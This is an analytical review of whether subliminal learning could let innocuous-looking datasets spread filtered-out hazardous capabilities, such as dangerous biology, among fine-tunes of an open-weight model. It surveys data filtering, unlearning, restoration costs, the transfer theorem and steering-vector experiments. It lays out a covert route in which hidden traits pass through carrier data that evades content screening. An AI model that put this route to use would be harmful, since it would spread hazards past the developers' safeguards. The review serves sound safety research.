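# Whether innocuous-looking datasets could spread hazardous capabilities among copies of one open-weight model

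## The feared scenario and the five claims it rests on

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. Developers cannot control what people do with such a model after releasing it, so before training, some remove text on hazardous subjects, especially dangerous biology, from the training data. A model trained without that text should be less useful to someone who wants to misuse it. Subliminal learning, which researchers described in July 2025, raises doubt about how well this precaution would work. In subliminal learning, one language model acquires a trait of another by training on the other model's output, even though that output is unrelated to the trait.

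In the scenario that joins these two things, a developer releases a model without the hazardous material. Someone with the relevant texts and some computing power teaches a copy of the model the missing subject. They then have that copy produce something dull, such as lists of numbers or answers to everyday questions, and publish the output as a free dataset. Nothing in it looks dangerous to a reader or an automatic check. Other people who are adapting the same released model for their own purposes download the dataset and train on it. Their models gain some of the hazardous capability, possibly without any of them knowing.

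### Weights, bases and filters

A developer first pretrains a language model by running an enormous body of text through it and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor requests and block answers. Once it publishes them, anyone can alter the model. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab's account of its own release policy, acknowledges that release is irreversible.

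Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to help, because a modest amount of further training usually undoes the refusals. Filtering the pretraining data is meant to limit what the model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter. A keyword list flagged documents containing several suspect terms, and a small classifier then judged whether those documents dealt with biology chosen as a proxy for weapons-relevant knowledge. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining collection. Models pretrained on the remaining data did as well on tests of general ability as models trained without filtering. A filtered model is one with this kind of gap in its pretraining data.

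Developers also use the method in real products. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, counts stringent filtering among the most promising safeguards for open weights and notes that developers have sometimes cited it to justify releasing a model at all. An easy way around filtering would therefore weaken both the safeguard and the case for some releases.

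People often fine-tune released weights, which means training them further on a smaller body of data, to make the model better at legal drafting, for example, or at Portuguese. The particular set of weights they start from is the base, and each resulting model is a fine-tune of that base. Two models of identical design and size are different bases if they come from separate pretraining runs, and this matters a good deal for subliminal learning.

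Fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the model, but many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For a weight matrix W, LoRA learns a correction BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. The narrow dimension they share is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA add-on of rank 8 has about 65,000. The reduction can be far greater over a whole model. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

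People share models and datasets on model hubs, websites where anyone can upload or download them. The largest, Hugging Face, holds over three million models and one million public datasets, according to its *Hub documentation*. Much of what people download there has been adapted from something else. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the site's traffic, found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two rounds of adaptation away from the original. A dataset can thus influence a model whose eventual user knows only the name of the last person to modify it.

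### Two ways to learn from a teacher

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms, which it traces to papers of 2015 and 2016. How relevant an experiment is to the feared scenario depends on which form it uses.

A language model generates each token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then drawing one. For example, a teacher partway through a number list might give 8% to "654", 7% to "823" and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens, and then draw "654". In sampled-text training, the student is trained only on the "654". In probability training, it is trained to match the teacher's probabilities, or at least the largest of them. If T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and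 student give to token v, sampled-text training reduces −log S(y), where y is the token the teacher drew. Probability training reduces −Σ T(v) log S(v), summed over the whole vocabulary.

The first quantity, averaged over all the tokens the teacher might have drawn, equals the second. Sampled text therefore moves the student in the same direction on average, but with a lot of noise, and a faint signal may take much more data to show. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that students trained on probabilities acquired a teacher's preferences more consistently and with less training. An ordinary published dataset contains text and no probabilities, so an experiment that works only with probability training is weaker evidence for the scenario than one that works with sampled text.

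### The owl experiment

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) named the phenomenon. *Nature* published the work in April 2026. The main experiment used sampled text throughout.

Cloud and colleagues turned an ordinary chat model into a teacher with a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every request. The prompt told the model that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They then asked this teacher to continue short sequences of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical request, which lists five numbers, beginning with 192 and 437, and asks for up to ten more of at most three digits each, with nothing else in the reply. The teacher's answer starts 654, 823, 571. Cloud and colleagues discarded every answer that departed from the required format, so the remaining answers contained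 no words about owls or anything else. These answers were carrier data, meaning teacher output on a subject unrelated to the trait.

The student was a fresh copy of the model the teacher had come from, without the owl instruction. The researchers fine-tuned it on the requests and the surviving answers, then asked it in many different wordings to name its favourite animal. It named owls considerably more often than before, and the same happened when the preference was for other animals or for trees.

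Two comparisons support the conclusion that the teacher's preference caused the change. The first uses the original model, before any fine-tuning, to measure how often it would have said "owl" anyway. The second uses a control student, fine-tuned in the same way on numbers from the same model without the owl instruction. If training on number lists changed a model's preferences at random, the control student's preferences would change too.

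*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a replication with cats in place of owls. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, named the cat in 3.1% of its answers. After training, the control student named it in 2.9% of its answers, and the student of the cat-loving teacher named it in 91.1%.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect overall but found that it varied widely. Using the original code, the researchers had each teacher write 30,000 answers, filtered them and kept 10,000 for training. They then asked each student 50 neutral questions, 100 times each. When the teacher professed to love Donald Trump, the Qwen student named Trump in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. For elephants,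 dogs and tigers, the training made Qwen slightly less likely to name the animal. The Ministral model showed almost no effect for any trait. After training on numbers from animal-loving teachers, Qwen also gave a proper answer to the favourite-animal question only about half the time, down from almost always.

The method of fine-tuning can matter as much as the choice of model. Feng and colleagues trained copies of one model on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, while a student trained with a rank-1 LoRA adapter did so 87% of the time. They chose each student's learning rate to maximize the preference, so 87% is closer to a best case than to what a casual user would get.

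Cloud and colleagues also found that a teacher with broadly harmful tendencies passed them on through numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. In other runs, traits passed through program code or step-by-step reasoning on mathematics problems. The effect appeared only when teacher and student shared a base model, though Tang and colleagues have since found exceptions.

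A favourite animal and a harmful persona are both dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in ways the model was already capable of. Any chat model can write the word "owl", and the training only made it more likely to. The feared scenario requires a capability to pass from one copy to another. That capability could be a skill, which is the ability to compute correct answers to new cases of a task, such as counting the letters in a phrase. It could be factual knowledge, which is specific stored information that nobody could work out from general ability, such as the melting point of an obscure alloy. It could also combine the two, as hazardous expertise presumably does.

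The 2025 evidence from language models concerned dispositions. In October 2026, *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) and a paper by Mansurov and colleagues each reported that something closer to a capability had passed through unrelated data.

### The argument in five premises

The feared scenario requires all five claims to be true, so it can be no more likely than the least likely of them. Most of the claims can also be true to different degrees. For example, a laboratory experiment could detect a capability passing between copies even if it lost most of its strength at each step and was of no use to anyone.

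1. *Someone can put the missing capability into a filtered model.* There is a tension in this premise. If filling the gap takes a great deal of data and expertise, few people could produce the teacher, and those few would already hold the hazardous material. If it takes very little, the filter was not much of a barrier to begin with, and nobody needs an elaborate way round it. "What a filtered model lacks and how hard it is to put back" looks at the evidence on the cost.

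2. *That model's outputs on unrelated subjects carry the capability.* It is not obvious why a list of numbers should contain any trace of what its author knows about something else. "Why unrelated data can carry anything at all" examines the proposed explanations. "Dispositions and skills: what has been shown to pass" and "Factual knowledge: early evidence and its weaknesses" then test the premise for each kind of trait. A natural measure of success is the share of the teacher's gain, the student's improvement over the base divided by the teacher's improvement over the base. If the base scores 20% on some test, the teacher 80% and the student 35%, the share is a quarter.

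3. *Other people's fine-tunes of the base absorb it under the training methods that people really use.* Students in the experiments start from exactly the teacher's base and usually train on carrier data alone, with settings the researchers picked. Somebody adapting a model at home or in a company may start from a version that others have already altered, mix several datasets together, and choose settings for reasons that have nothing to do with subliminal learning. "Which other fine-tunes would absorb it" asks how much of the effect survives these differences.

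4. *Screening does not stop the data.* Content screening means judging a dataset by what its text says, whether a keyword list, a classifier, a language model or a human reader does the judging. Cloud and colleagues had language models look for the hidden traits in their data and also inspected many examples by hand, without reliable success. Failure of this one kind of check does not show that every kind would fail, since one can also ask where a dataset came from, or test the models that people train on it. "What content screening misses and what other checks could find" covers both.

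5. *The route offers something that simpler ones do not.* A person who has taught a filtered model a hazardous subject could just upload that model, or share the texts used to teach it. Either would deliver the capability whole, to people who actually want it. The hidden dataset has to have some advantage to set against this, perhaps in escaping notice or in reaching people who would never knowingly download such a model. Even if the other four premises were true, the scenario would add little to the existing danger without such an advantage. "What the route would add to simpler ones" makes the comparison.

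## What a filtered model lacks and how hard it is to put back

The scenario begins with someone teaching a filtered model the subject its developer left out. How hard that is depends on why the model fails at the subject, and two models can give equally bad answers for different reasons.

### Suppressed and absent knowledge

Knowledge is suppressed if it is in a model's weights but later training keeps it out of the answers, and absent if it never entered the weights because the pretraining data did not contain it.

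Most attempts at unlearning, or making a trained model forget something, seem to suppress the knowledge rather than remove it. Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, scrambles the model's internal activity whenever the input concerns the forbidden subject. This makes the answers useless, but the information remains, and a little training exposes it. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a study of unlearning, found that unlearned models fully regained the knowledge after fine-tuning on a small number of relevant samples. Training on biology samples even restored answers about cybersecurity, which those samples are unlikely to have taught, so the training presumably unblocked something the weights already held.

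The feared scenario is only interesting if the model lacks the hazardous knowledge. If the knowledge is merely suppressed, every copy of the released model already contains it, and a hidden dataset would just have to push the copies towards using it, which is close to what happened in the owl experiment. A student that improves on a suppressed subject after training on unrelated data may therefore have received no knowledge from its teacher. If the knowledge is absent, lists of numbers or everyday answers would have to carry the facts themselves, or something equivalent.

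### What Deep Ignorance removed

The best evidence that filtering leaves a language model without the filtered knowledge comes from O'Brien and colleagues. They pretrained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens were web text, and the last 50 billion were a richer mixture that included a lot of science. The models differed only in how their data was filtered, so differences between them can be attributed to the filter.

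One model was trained on unfiltered data. For another, the researchers applied the strict, keyword-only filter throughout, which removed about 8% of the web documents and 9.36% of those in the richer mixture. A milder version used the same strict rule for the web text but kept flagged documents in the mixture if the classifier judged them harmless, so it removed only 4.96% of the mixture. The keyword list had 6,178 terms. In tests it caught about 98% of the documents on the target subject, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged, depending on the test set, were on that subject.

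O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions, rather than testing knowledge of real weapons. The questions cover biology that is related to biological threats but that the set's makers consider harmless in itself. Guessing should earn 25% on such a test, yet always picking the longest answer earns 46%. The researchers therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model does not see the options side by side and the researchers calculate which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability.

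The unfiltered model scored 43% on the multiple-choice questions and 36% on the harder version. The strictly filtered model scored 35% and 24%, and the mildly filtered model 34% and 27%, so both did about as well as guessing on the harder version. Their scores on the multiple-choice questions were nine or ten points above chance, which could reflect leftover knowledge or an ability to eliminate weak options. Unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap between the models, since extra practice on multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the unfiltered and mildly filtered models by about two points each.

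These models are weak, and even the unfiltered one had little of this knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size from Meta, scored 65% and 46% on the same two tests. The experiment shows that a filter can keep a small amount of knowledge out of a small model. A stronger model would learn more of this material from unfiltered data, but it might also infer some of the missing material from the filtered data.

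### Facts rather than skills

The filtered models could still use the missing information when somebody supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the papers on the target subject. They report that the filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract, but came near the unfiltered model's score when the abstract was included with the question.

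The filter had apparently removed factual knowledge but left most of the model's skill at reading and reasoning about it. A dataset that restored the capability would therefore have to teach the model many particular facts, because sharpening a general ability it already had would not be enough.

Filtering is much less effective against dispositions, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests, than against technical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also examined a 1.7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had pretrained without toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests than its unfiltered counterpart, and examples placed in the prompt swayed it more easily. They tentatively suggest that a model needs no precise information to be toxic or compliant, so removing harmful text doesn't leave the kind of gap that removing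 technical papers does.

### How much came back under retraining

To test how durable the gap was, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models directly on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They took the text from the same body of scientific papers that the question writers had used, so it suited the test about as well as any text could.

All the models' scores rose. The researchers plot the results as curves and give no single figure for the recovery, but they report that the filtered models were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered one at the end. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little of this training.

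Another team reads the result less favourably. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) say that recovering the lost performance takes up to 305 million tokens. The two teams may be measuring recovery differently. A retrained model could match the unfiltered model's original score and still trail an unfiltered model given the same extra training.

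O'Brien and colleagues repeated the exercise with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in place of the biology papers. The filtered models' scores on the proxy questions did not change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Unrelated text does not undo every unlearning method, though, and it restored nothing in the models that *Beyond Forgetting* tested. The filtered models' result is a useful control for the feared scenario because it shows that fine-tuning on something else is not enough for them to regain the subject. If a student did regain it from number lists, the cause would have to be something the teacher had put into the numbers.

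In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that missing information alone explains the slower relearning in these models.

Even on the favourable reading, the computing cost is trivial. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could run thousands more for very little money. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing time, if a suitable collection of text already exists.

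Most of the difficulty in restoring what the filter removed lies in assembling the training material. The proxy collection holds 24,453 papers, and its makers reported spending over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and questions. O'Brien and colleagues expect a collection on real hazards to be harder to assemble, because choosing the material takes expertise. They add that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a collection relates to what a model gains from it. The filter seems to be an obstacle mainly to people who lack this material, since those who have it can restore the knowledge fairly easily.

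### Filtering by the word, and training against the subject

Two later methods try to leave less of the unwanted knowledge in the model. Both use medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and they succeed if the model loses its knowledge of medicine but keeps its knowledge of biology and everything else.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens rather than whole documents because models learn from scraps of text. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, picked up some French from stray phrases in English web pages. A document filter that caught every such scrap would have to discard a great deal of good text. Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier to mark the medical tokens in each document. In one variant, the model could read the marked tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other,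 a blank placeholder replaced them.

The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest one trained with placeholders predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the largest model did no better than an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. The 1.8-billion-parameter filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and some of their free-form answers were fluent but nonsensical, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. The filtered models did slightly worse in biology but not in other subjects.

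The figure of 7,000 reflects how little medicine the model learned during pretraining, not how much training it would take to put medicine back. Rathi and Radford measured that separately, by counting how much medical text a model needed before it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with a leading unlearning method, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. That is a far smaller advantage for document filtering than O'Brien and colleagues found over circuit breaking, though the tests and the unlearning methods differ.

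In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) go further by training the model to be worse at the subject while it learns everything else. They first removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they added one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical articles each model then had to train on before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

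| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, restoring the filtered capability took about 20 times as much text with DETER as with document filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. The models' performance on medical text recovered gradually rather than abruptly, as happens with unlearning, even though DETER also relies partly on suppression.

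Every model in the comparison caught up, and the absolute amounts of data were still small, as Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge. A hundred thousand tokens is roughly one book, and two million is roughly twenty.

One book's worth of text undid document filtering here, whereas 305 million tokens had not fully undone it for O'Brien and colleagues. Much of the difference probably comes from what the two teams measured. Predicting the next word of a medical article depends heavily on vocabulary and phrasing, which a model can pick up quickly, but answering a question about a finding requires knowing that finding. A model could therefore match the unfiltered one at predicting medical prose while lacking many of the facts, and the facts matter more for the scenario. The small models in the DETER study also had less medicine to catch up on, since even the unfiltered models were only about a seventh the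 size of those in Deep Ignorance.

### Biological sequence models

The results that look worst for filtering come from models trained on DNA and protein sequences. Evo 2 is an open-weight model that predicts DNA much as a language model predicts words. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes tests of the 7-billion-parameter version by a team from Princeton, Scale AI and other institutions. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on related viruses, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor, the model predicted sequences of the excluded kind about as well as harmless sequences of a kind it had trained on. The team also found signals in the model's internal activity, before any fine-tuning, that predicted the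 effects of mutations about as well as an unfiltered model did. This suggests that the filtered model already had part of the ability.

The unfiltered model in that comparison was a protein model of a different design, so the comparison cannot show how much ability the filter removed. Wei and colleagues also report that the filtered model's predictions of mutational effects had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true values, where 1 would be perfect, and they consider this far too low for reliable misuse.

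Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the data, keeping the training otherwise the same. Filtering out viral proteins hurt performance on them, more so in larger models, but barely changed performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the excluded protein families recovered almost all of the lost performance. The computing time cost more for larger models, but only $47 to $79 even for the largest.

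There are reasons to expect language models to behave differently. A sequence model learns statistical regularities that related organisms share through common ancestry and chemistry. When a developer removes one group of viruses, the data on their relatives and the rest of biology still contain much of what the model needs to predict them, and a brief exposure may be enough for it to extend the pattern. This is closer to a skill than to factual knowledge. Much of the expertise in text has no such structure. Nobody can derive the name of a reagent or the result of a particular experiment from general familiarity with scientific language. Consistent with this, the filtered language models were at chance on the harder version of the questions and made only partial progress after hundreds of millions of tokens.

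But the line between the two is not sharp. Part of any technical subject follows from principles, and a capable language model could presumably rebuild that part from neighbouring fields. The sequence models show that removing documents does not always remove an ability, especially when the ability consists mostly of patterns that also occur elsewhere.

### The teacher sets the limit

The first premise holds at least in part for harmless proxies. Someone who already has a good collection of text on the missing subject can restore a fair amount of that knowledge to a filtered language model for less than $100. No experiment described here shows that a real hazardous subject can be restored to an expert's level, and cheap computing doesn't much help people who lack the texts.

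The rest of the scenario depends more on how good the teacher is than on what it cost to make. A competent teacher has to exist before any data can carry its competence. The data come from the teacher's weights, so they cannot contain facts the teacher failed to learn, and they may pass on whatever it learned wrongly. A student could still beat its teacher on a particular test, by luck or because its owner also trained it on something relevant. In practice, though, the teacher's competence limits what students can get from the carrier data alone.

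The Deep Ignorance scores suggest how low that ceiling can be. Suppose, generously, that retraining had raised the strictly filtered model's score on the harder questions from 24% to the unfiltered model's original 36%. If a student then received a quarter of the teacher's gain through unrelated data, it would score about 27%. With 1,076 questions, chance typically moves a score by about 1.3 points either way, so the student's improvement would be just large enough to notice but too small to be useful. A teacher built from a stronger base could have much more to pass on. The section "Factual knowledge: early evidence and its weaknesses" considers whether a faint signal in unrelated data can deliver facts that hundreds of millions of tokens of plain text only partly restored.

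The difficulty of making the teacher does not limit how far the capability could spread. If hidden transfer worked well, only one person would have to assemble the texts and train a model on them. Others could then gain the capability by training on that model's data, without needing the texts or the expertise.

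## Why unrelated data can carry anything at all

A language model uses the same weights for everything it writes. Training it to answer questions about metallurgy changes some of the weights it also uses to continue a list of numbers, so the probability it gives to "654" might go from 7.8% to 8%. A reader could find no meaning in that change. But when a second copy of the original model trains on numbers the first copy generated after its training, it has to adjust its weights to fit them, and one way to do that is to make the same changes the metallurgy training made.

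Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that formalizes this intuition. The theorem makes the second premise plausible but establishes less about capabilities than it first seems to.

### The theorem and its derivation

Models learn by gradient descent. The training program works out which tiny change to the weights would reduce the current error fastest, makes that change, and repeats. A model's weights can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Cloud and colleagues proved that if the student and teacher started from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs on any inputs moves it towards the teacher in this space, for a single, sufficiently small step. The one exception, which Madl (2026) points out in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, is a step at right angles to the teacher's direction,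 which brings the student no closer.

The core of the proof is short when the error is the squared difference between the two models' outputs. It uses these symbols:

- θ₀ is the list of weights from which teacher and student both start.
- Δ is the teacher's shift, the list of changes that its training made to those weights. The teacher's weights are therefore θ₀ + Δ.
- f(x, θ) is the list of outputs that a model with weights θ computes for an input x.
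- J is the Jacobian, a table with a row for each output and a column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that weight changes, measured at θ₀. It depends on x.
- E means the average over the carrier inputs, ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of a list's entries.
- η is the step size, a small positive number.

If the teacher's shift is small, its outputs differ from the student's by approximately

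f(x, θ₀ + Δ) − f(x, θ₀) ≈ JΔ.

The student's error is ½E‖f(x, θ) − f(x, θ₀ + Δ)‖². At θ₀, the gradient of this error, which is the direction in which it grows fastest, is approximately −E[JᵀJ]Δ. The student steps the opposite way, so

step ≈ η E[JᵀJ] Δ.

The inner product of the step and the teacher's shift shows whether they point in similar directions. To calculate it, one multiplies the corresponding entries and adds up the results. It is positive if the angle between the two is less than 90 degrees. Here it comes to

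Δᵀ(step) ≈ η E[ΔᵀJᵀJΔ] = η E‖JΔ‖².

An average of squares cannot be negative. It is zero only if JΔ is zero for every carrier input, which would mean that, to this approximation, the teacher's training did not change its outputs for those inputs. Otherwise, the student gets closer to the teacher, as long as the step is too small to overshoot.

Language models are usually trained to match tokens or probabilities rather than to minimize squared differences. The result still holds, because changing the error measure only adds a weighting between Jᵀ and J, which cannot make the inner product negative. A student trained on sampled text takes the same step on average as one trained on the teacher's probabilities, plus a random error.

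The theorem covers one step, but real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) explains that J changes as the student moves, so later steps may not move the student toward the teacher. The approximation also gets worse as the teacher's shift grows. In the paper's experiments on small networks, students improved as the teacher moved further from the starting weights, but only up to a point, after which they got worse. A teacher that has learned a whole missing subject has presumably moved much further than one that has learned to like cats, so the theorem is a less reliable guide to whether hazardous capabilities would spread.

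### Some directions barely show

The derivation does not depend on what the teacher's shift does. The shift could make the teacher choose cats more often as a favorite animal, count letters better or recall a thousand chemical facts, and the student's first step would still not point away from that shift. This is the best theoretical reason to expect that capabilities can transfer as well as dispositions.

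However, a student that copied the teacher exactly would move by Δ, whereas the first step is proportional to E[JᵀJ]Δ. The matrix E[JᵀJ] enlarges some parts of the shift and shrinks others. For any matrix of this form, there is a set of perpendicular directions along which it simply multiplies by a number, λ. This number is the direction's sensitivity, the average squared change in the carrier outputs when the weights move one unit that way. If the matrix stays constant during training, each step closes a fraction ηλ of the remaining gap along that direction. After k steps, the student has recovered a share of the teacher's shift equal to

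1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the teacher's training moved both by one unit. The carrier outputs have sensitivity 1 to the first weight and 0.01 to the second, and the step size is 0.5.

| Steps | First weight recovered (λ = 1) | Second weight recovered (λ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 5% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 39% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 99% |

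If the first weight governs a preference and the second a capability, then after 100 steps the student has all of the preference and 39% of the shift behind the capability. The student's error is a poor measure of how much has transferred, because the second weight hardly affects the carrier outputs. After ten steps, the error has fallen by 99%, but the student has recovered only 5% of the second weight's shift.

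A direction with a sensitivity of exactly zero never recovers, however long the student trains. Zhang and Chen point out that large models have many such directions, since different changes to the weights can produce the same change in the outputs. The second premise therefore depends on how strongly a capability shows in data about something else, which the theorem does not determine.

### A network that learned digits from noise

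Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small image classifier, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network passes an image's 784 pixels through two layers of 256 units and produces ten outputs, one for each digit. The researchers added a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning.

The teacher trained on labelled digits, using only the ten digit outputs. This changed the two inner layers, which also feed the extra outputs, so the extra outputs changed too. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. Its training included no handwritten digits, no labels and none of the teacher's digit outputs, yet afterwards it could recognise digits.

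*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated the experiment 100 times with three extra outputs. On average, the student classified 55.3% of new digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

Reading unfamiliar digits is a skill, so a skill had already passed through unrelated data in 2025, though only in a toy network. The skill that passes is also specific to the teacher. In a variation by Madl, the teacher learned scrambled labels, with each digit consistently given another digit's name. The student picked up the same scrambled labelling, so it had copied what this teacher knew rather than just becoming better at processing images.

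Kitkana and Arora also checked whether the theorem's mechanism still operates over many steps. At each step, they compared the direction that would best imitate the extra outputs with the one that would best improve digit reading. The two were almost at right angles, averaging 0.0075 on a scale where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. They pointed even slightly the same way in only 78% of steps. But when the researchers removed the small shared part from every step, the student imitated the extra outputs as well as before but read digits no better than chance. The shared part had therefore produced nearly all of the skill by adding up over many steps.

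The number of extra outputs limits how much can pass from teacher to student. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* reports that accuracy rose sharply as the number went from one to ten, then levelled off. In *zroe1's shortform*, a series of forum posts, zroe1 found that the student's last inner layer learned roughly as many new directions as there were extra outputs. Digit reading therefore seems to need only a handful of directions.

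*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* argues that this bottleneck disappears in language models, which have tens of thousands of outputs, one for each token in the vocabulary. That claim seems too strong, because the carrier inputs also matter. In the paper's test, a teacher with a preference for cats produced three kinds of carrier data. Students named the cat 91% of the time after training on random numbers, 63% after gibberish and 34% after answers to medical questions. All three students had the full vocabulary, so its size cannot explain the difference.

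Zhang and Chen tested a harder case, in which the student sees only the outputs of an ordinary task. They trained networks to recognise both digits and items of clothing, then further trained one copy, the teacher, to mistake trousers for sandals and sandals for trousers while still reading digits correctly. The student, another copy of the original network, learned to match the teacher's digit outputs on images of digits. When the network was very narrow, the student confused trousers and sandals at about 41% of the teacher's rate, with large differences between runs. Wider versions passed on less of the confusion, and two convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, passed on practically none. Zhang and Chen estimate that only about 11% of the relevant part of the teacher's shift was visible in the narrow network's digit outputs.

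This experiment is closer to the feared scenario than the noise experiment is, because a published dataset of everyday answers also shows a model doing an ordinary task. But the setup is still very different from a language model, and the result depends heavily on the network's design. A simulated quantum network passed on about 95% of the confusion.

The theorem requires teacher and student to start from the same weights. In the digit experiment, students with the teacher's starting weights reached 75% accuracy, while those with different starting weights reached 9.5%, according to *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. The condition is sufficient but not strictly necessary. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Through Noise* that closely matched starting weights were unnecessary in a digit network if the output layers were compatible.

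Madl describes a similar exception in language models. Related words have similar entries in a model's output layer, so a teacher trained to favour "seven" also gives more probability to "eight" and "nine". When students trained on the teacher's probabilities with "seven" left out, the probability they gave to "seven" still rose from less than 0.01% to over 50%. Madl argues that this route does not depend on shared starting weights, because separately trained models learn similar relations between words. But data that favours "eight" and "nine" is partly related to "seven", and this route seems suited to passing on preferences for particular words rather than knowledge.

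### The steering-vector account

The theorem does not strictly apply to the owl experiment. That teacher was instructed to love owls but had the same weights as the student, so its shift Δ was zero. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that covers such cases.

For each token, every layer of a language model passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Blank and colleagues used for most of their tests, the list has 3,584 entries. A steering vector is a fixed list of the same length that someone adds to the activations to change the model's behaviour. One vector might make the model talk like a pirate, and another might make it favour cats.

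Blank and colleagues propose that an instruction to love cats acts largely like a steering vector, and that the student learns to add a similar vector to its own activations. They measured the teacher's vector by averaging the difference in the model's activations on requests for numbers with and without the instruction. They measured the student's by comparing its activations before and after fine-tuning. The two vectors became more alike as training went on, while a control student's changes stayed almost unrelated to the teacher's vector.

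They then tested whether the vectors caused the transfer. When they left the instruction in place but removed the teacher's vector from its activations while it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. When they dropped the instruction and added only the vector, its students still acquired the preference. In a trained student, undoing the change along its own vector removed more than half of the preference.

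This suggests how numbers unrelated to cats can pass on a preference for them. The vector makes the word "cat" more likely, but it also shifts the probabilities of numbers in ways specific to that model. Filtering removes any mention of cats but leaves those shifts. The student can reproduce them by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. In support of this, Blank and colleagues found that adding the teacher's vector to the untrained model made the teacher's numbers easier to predict. The improvement was about a third of what the full instruction achieved.

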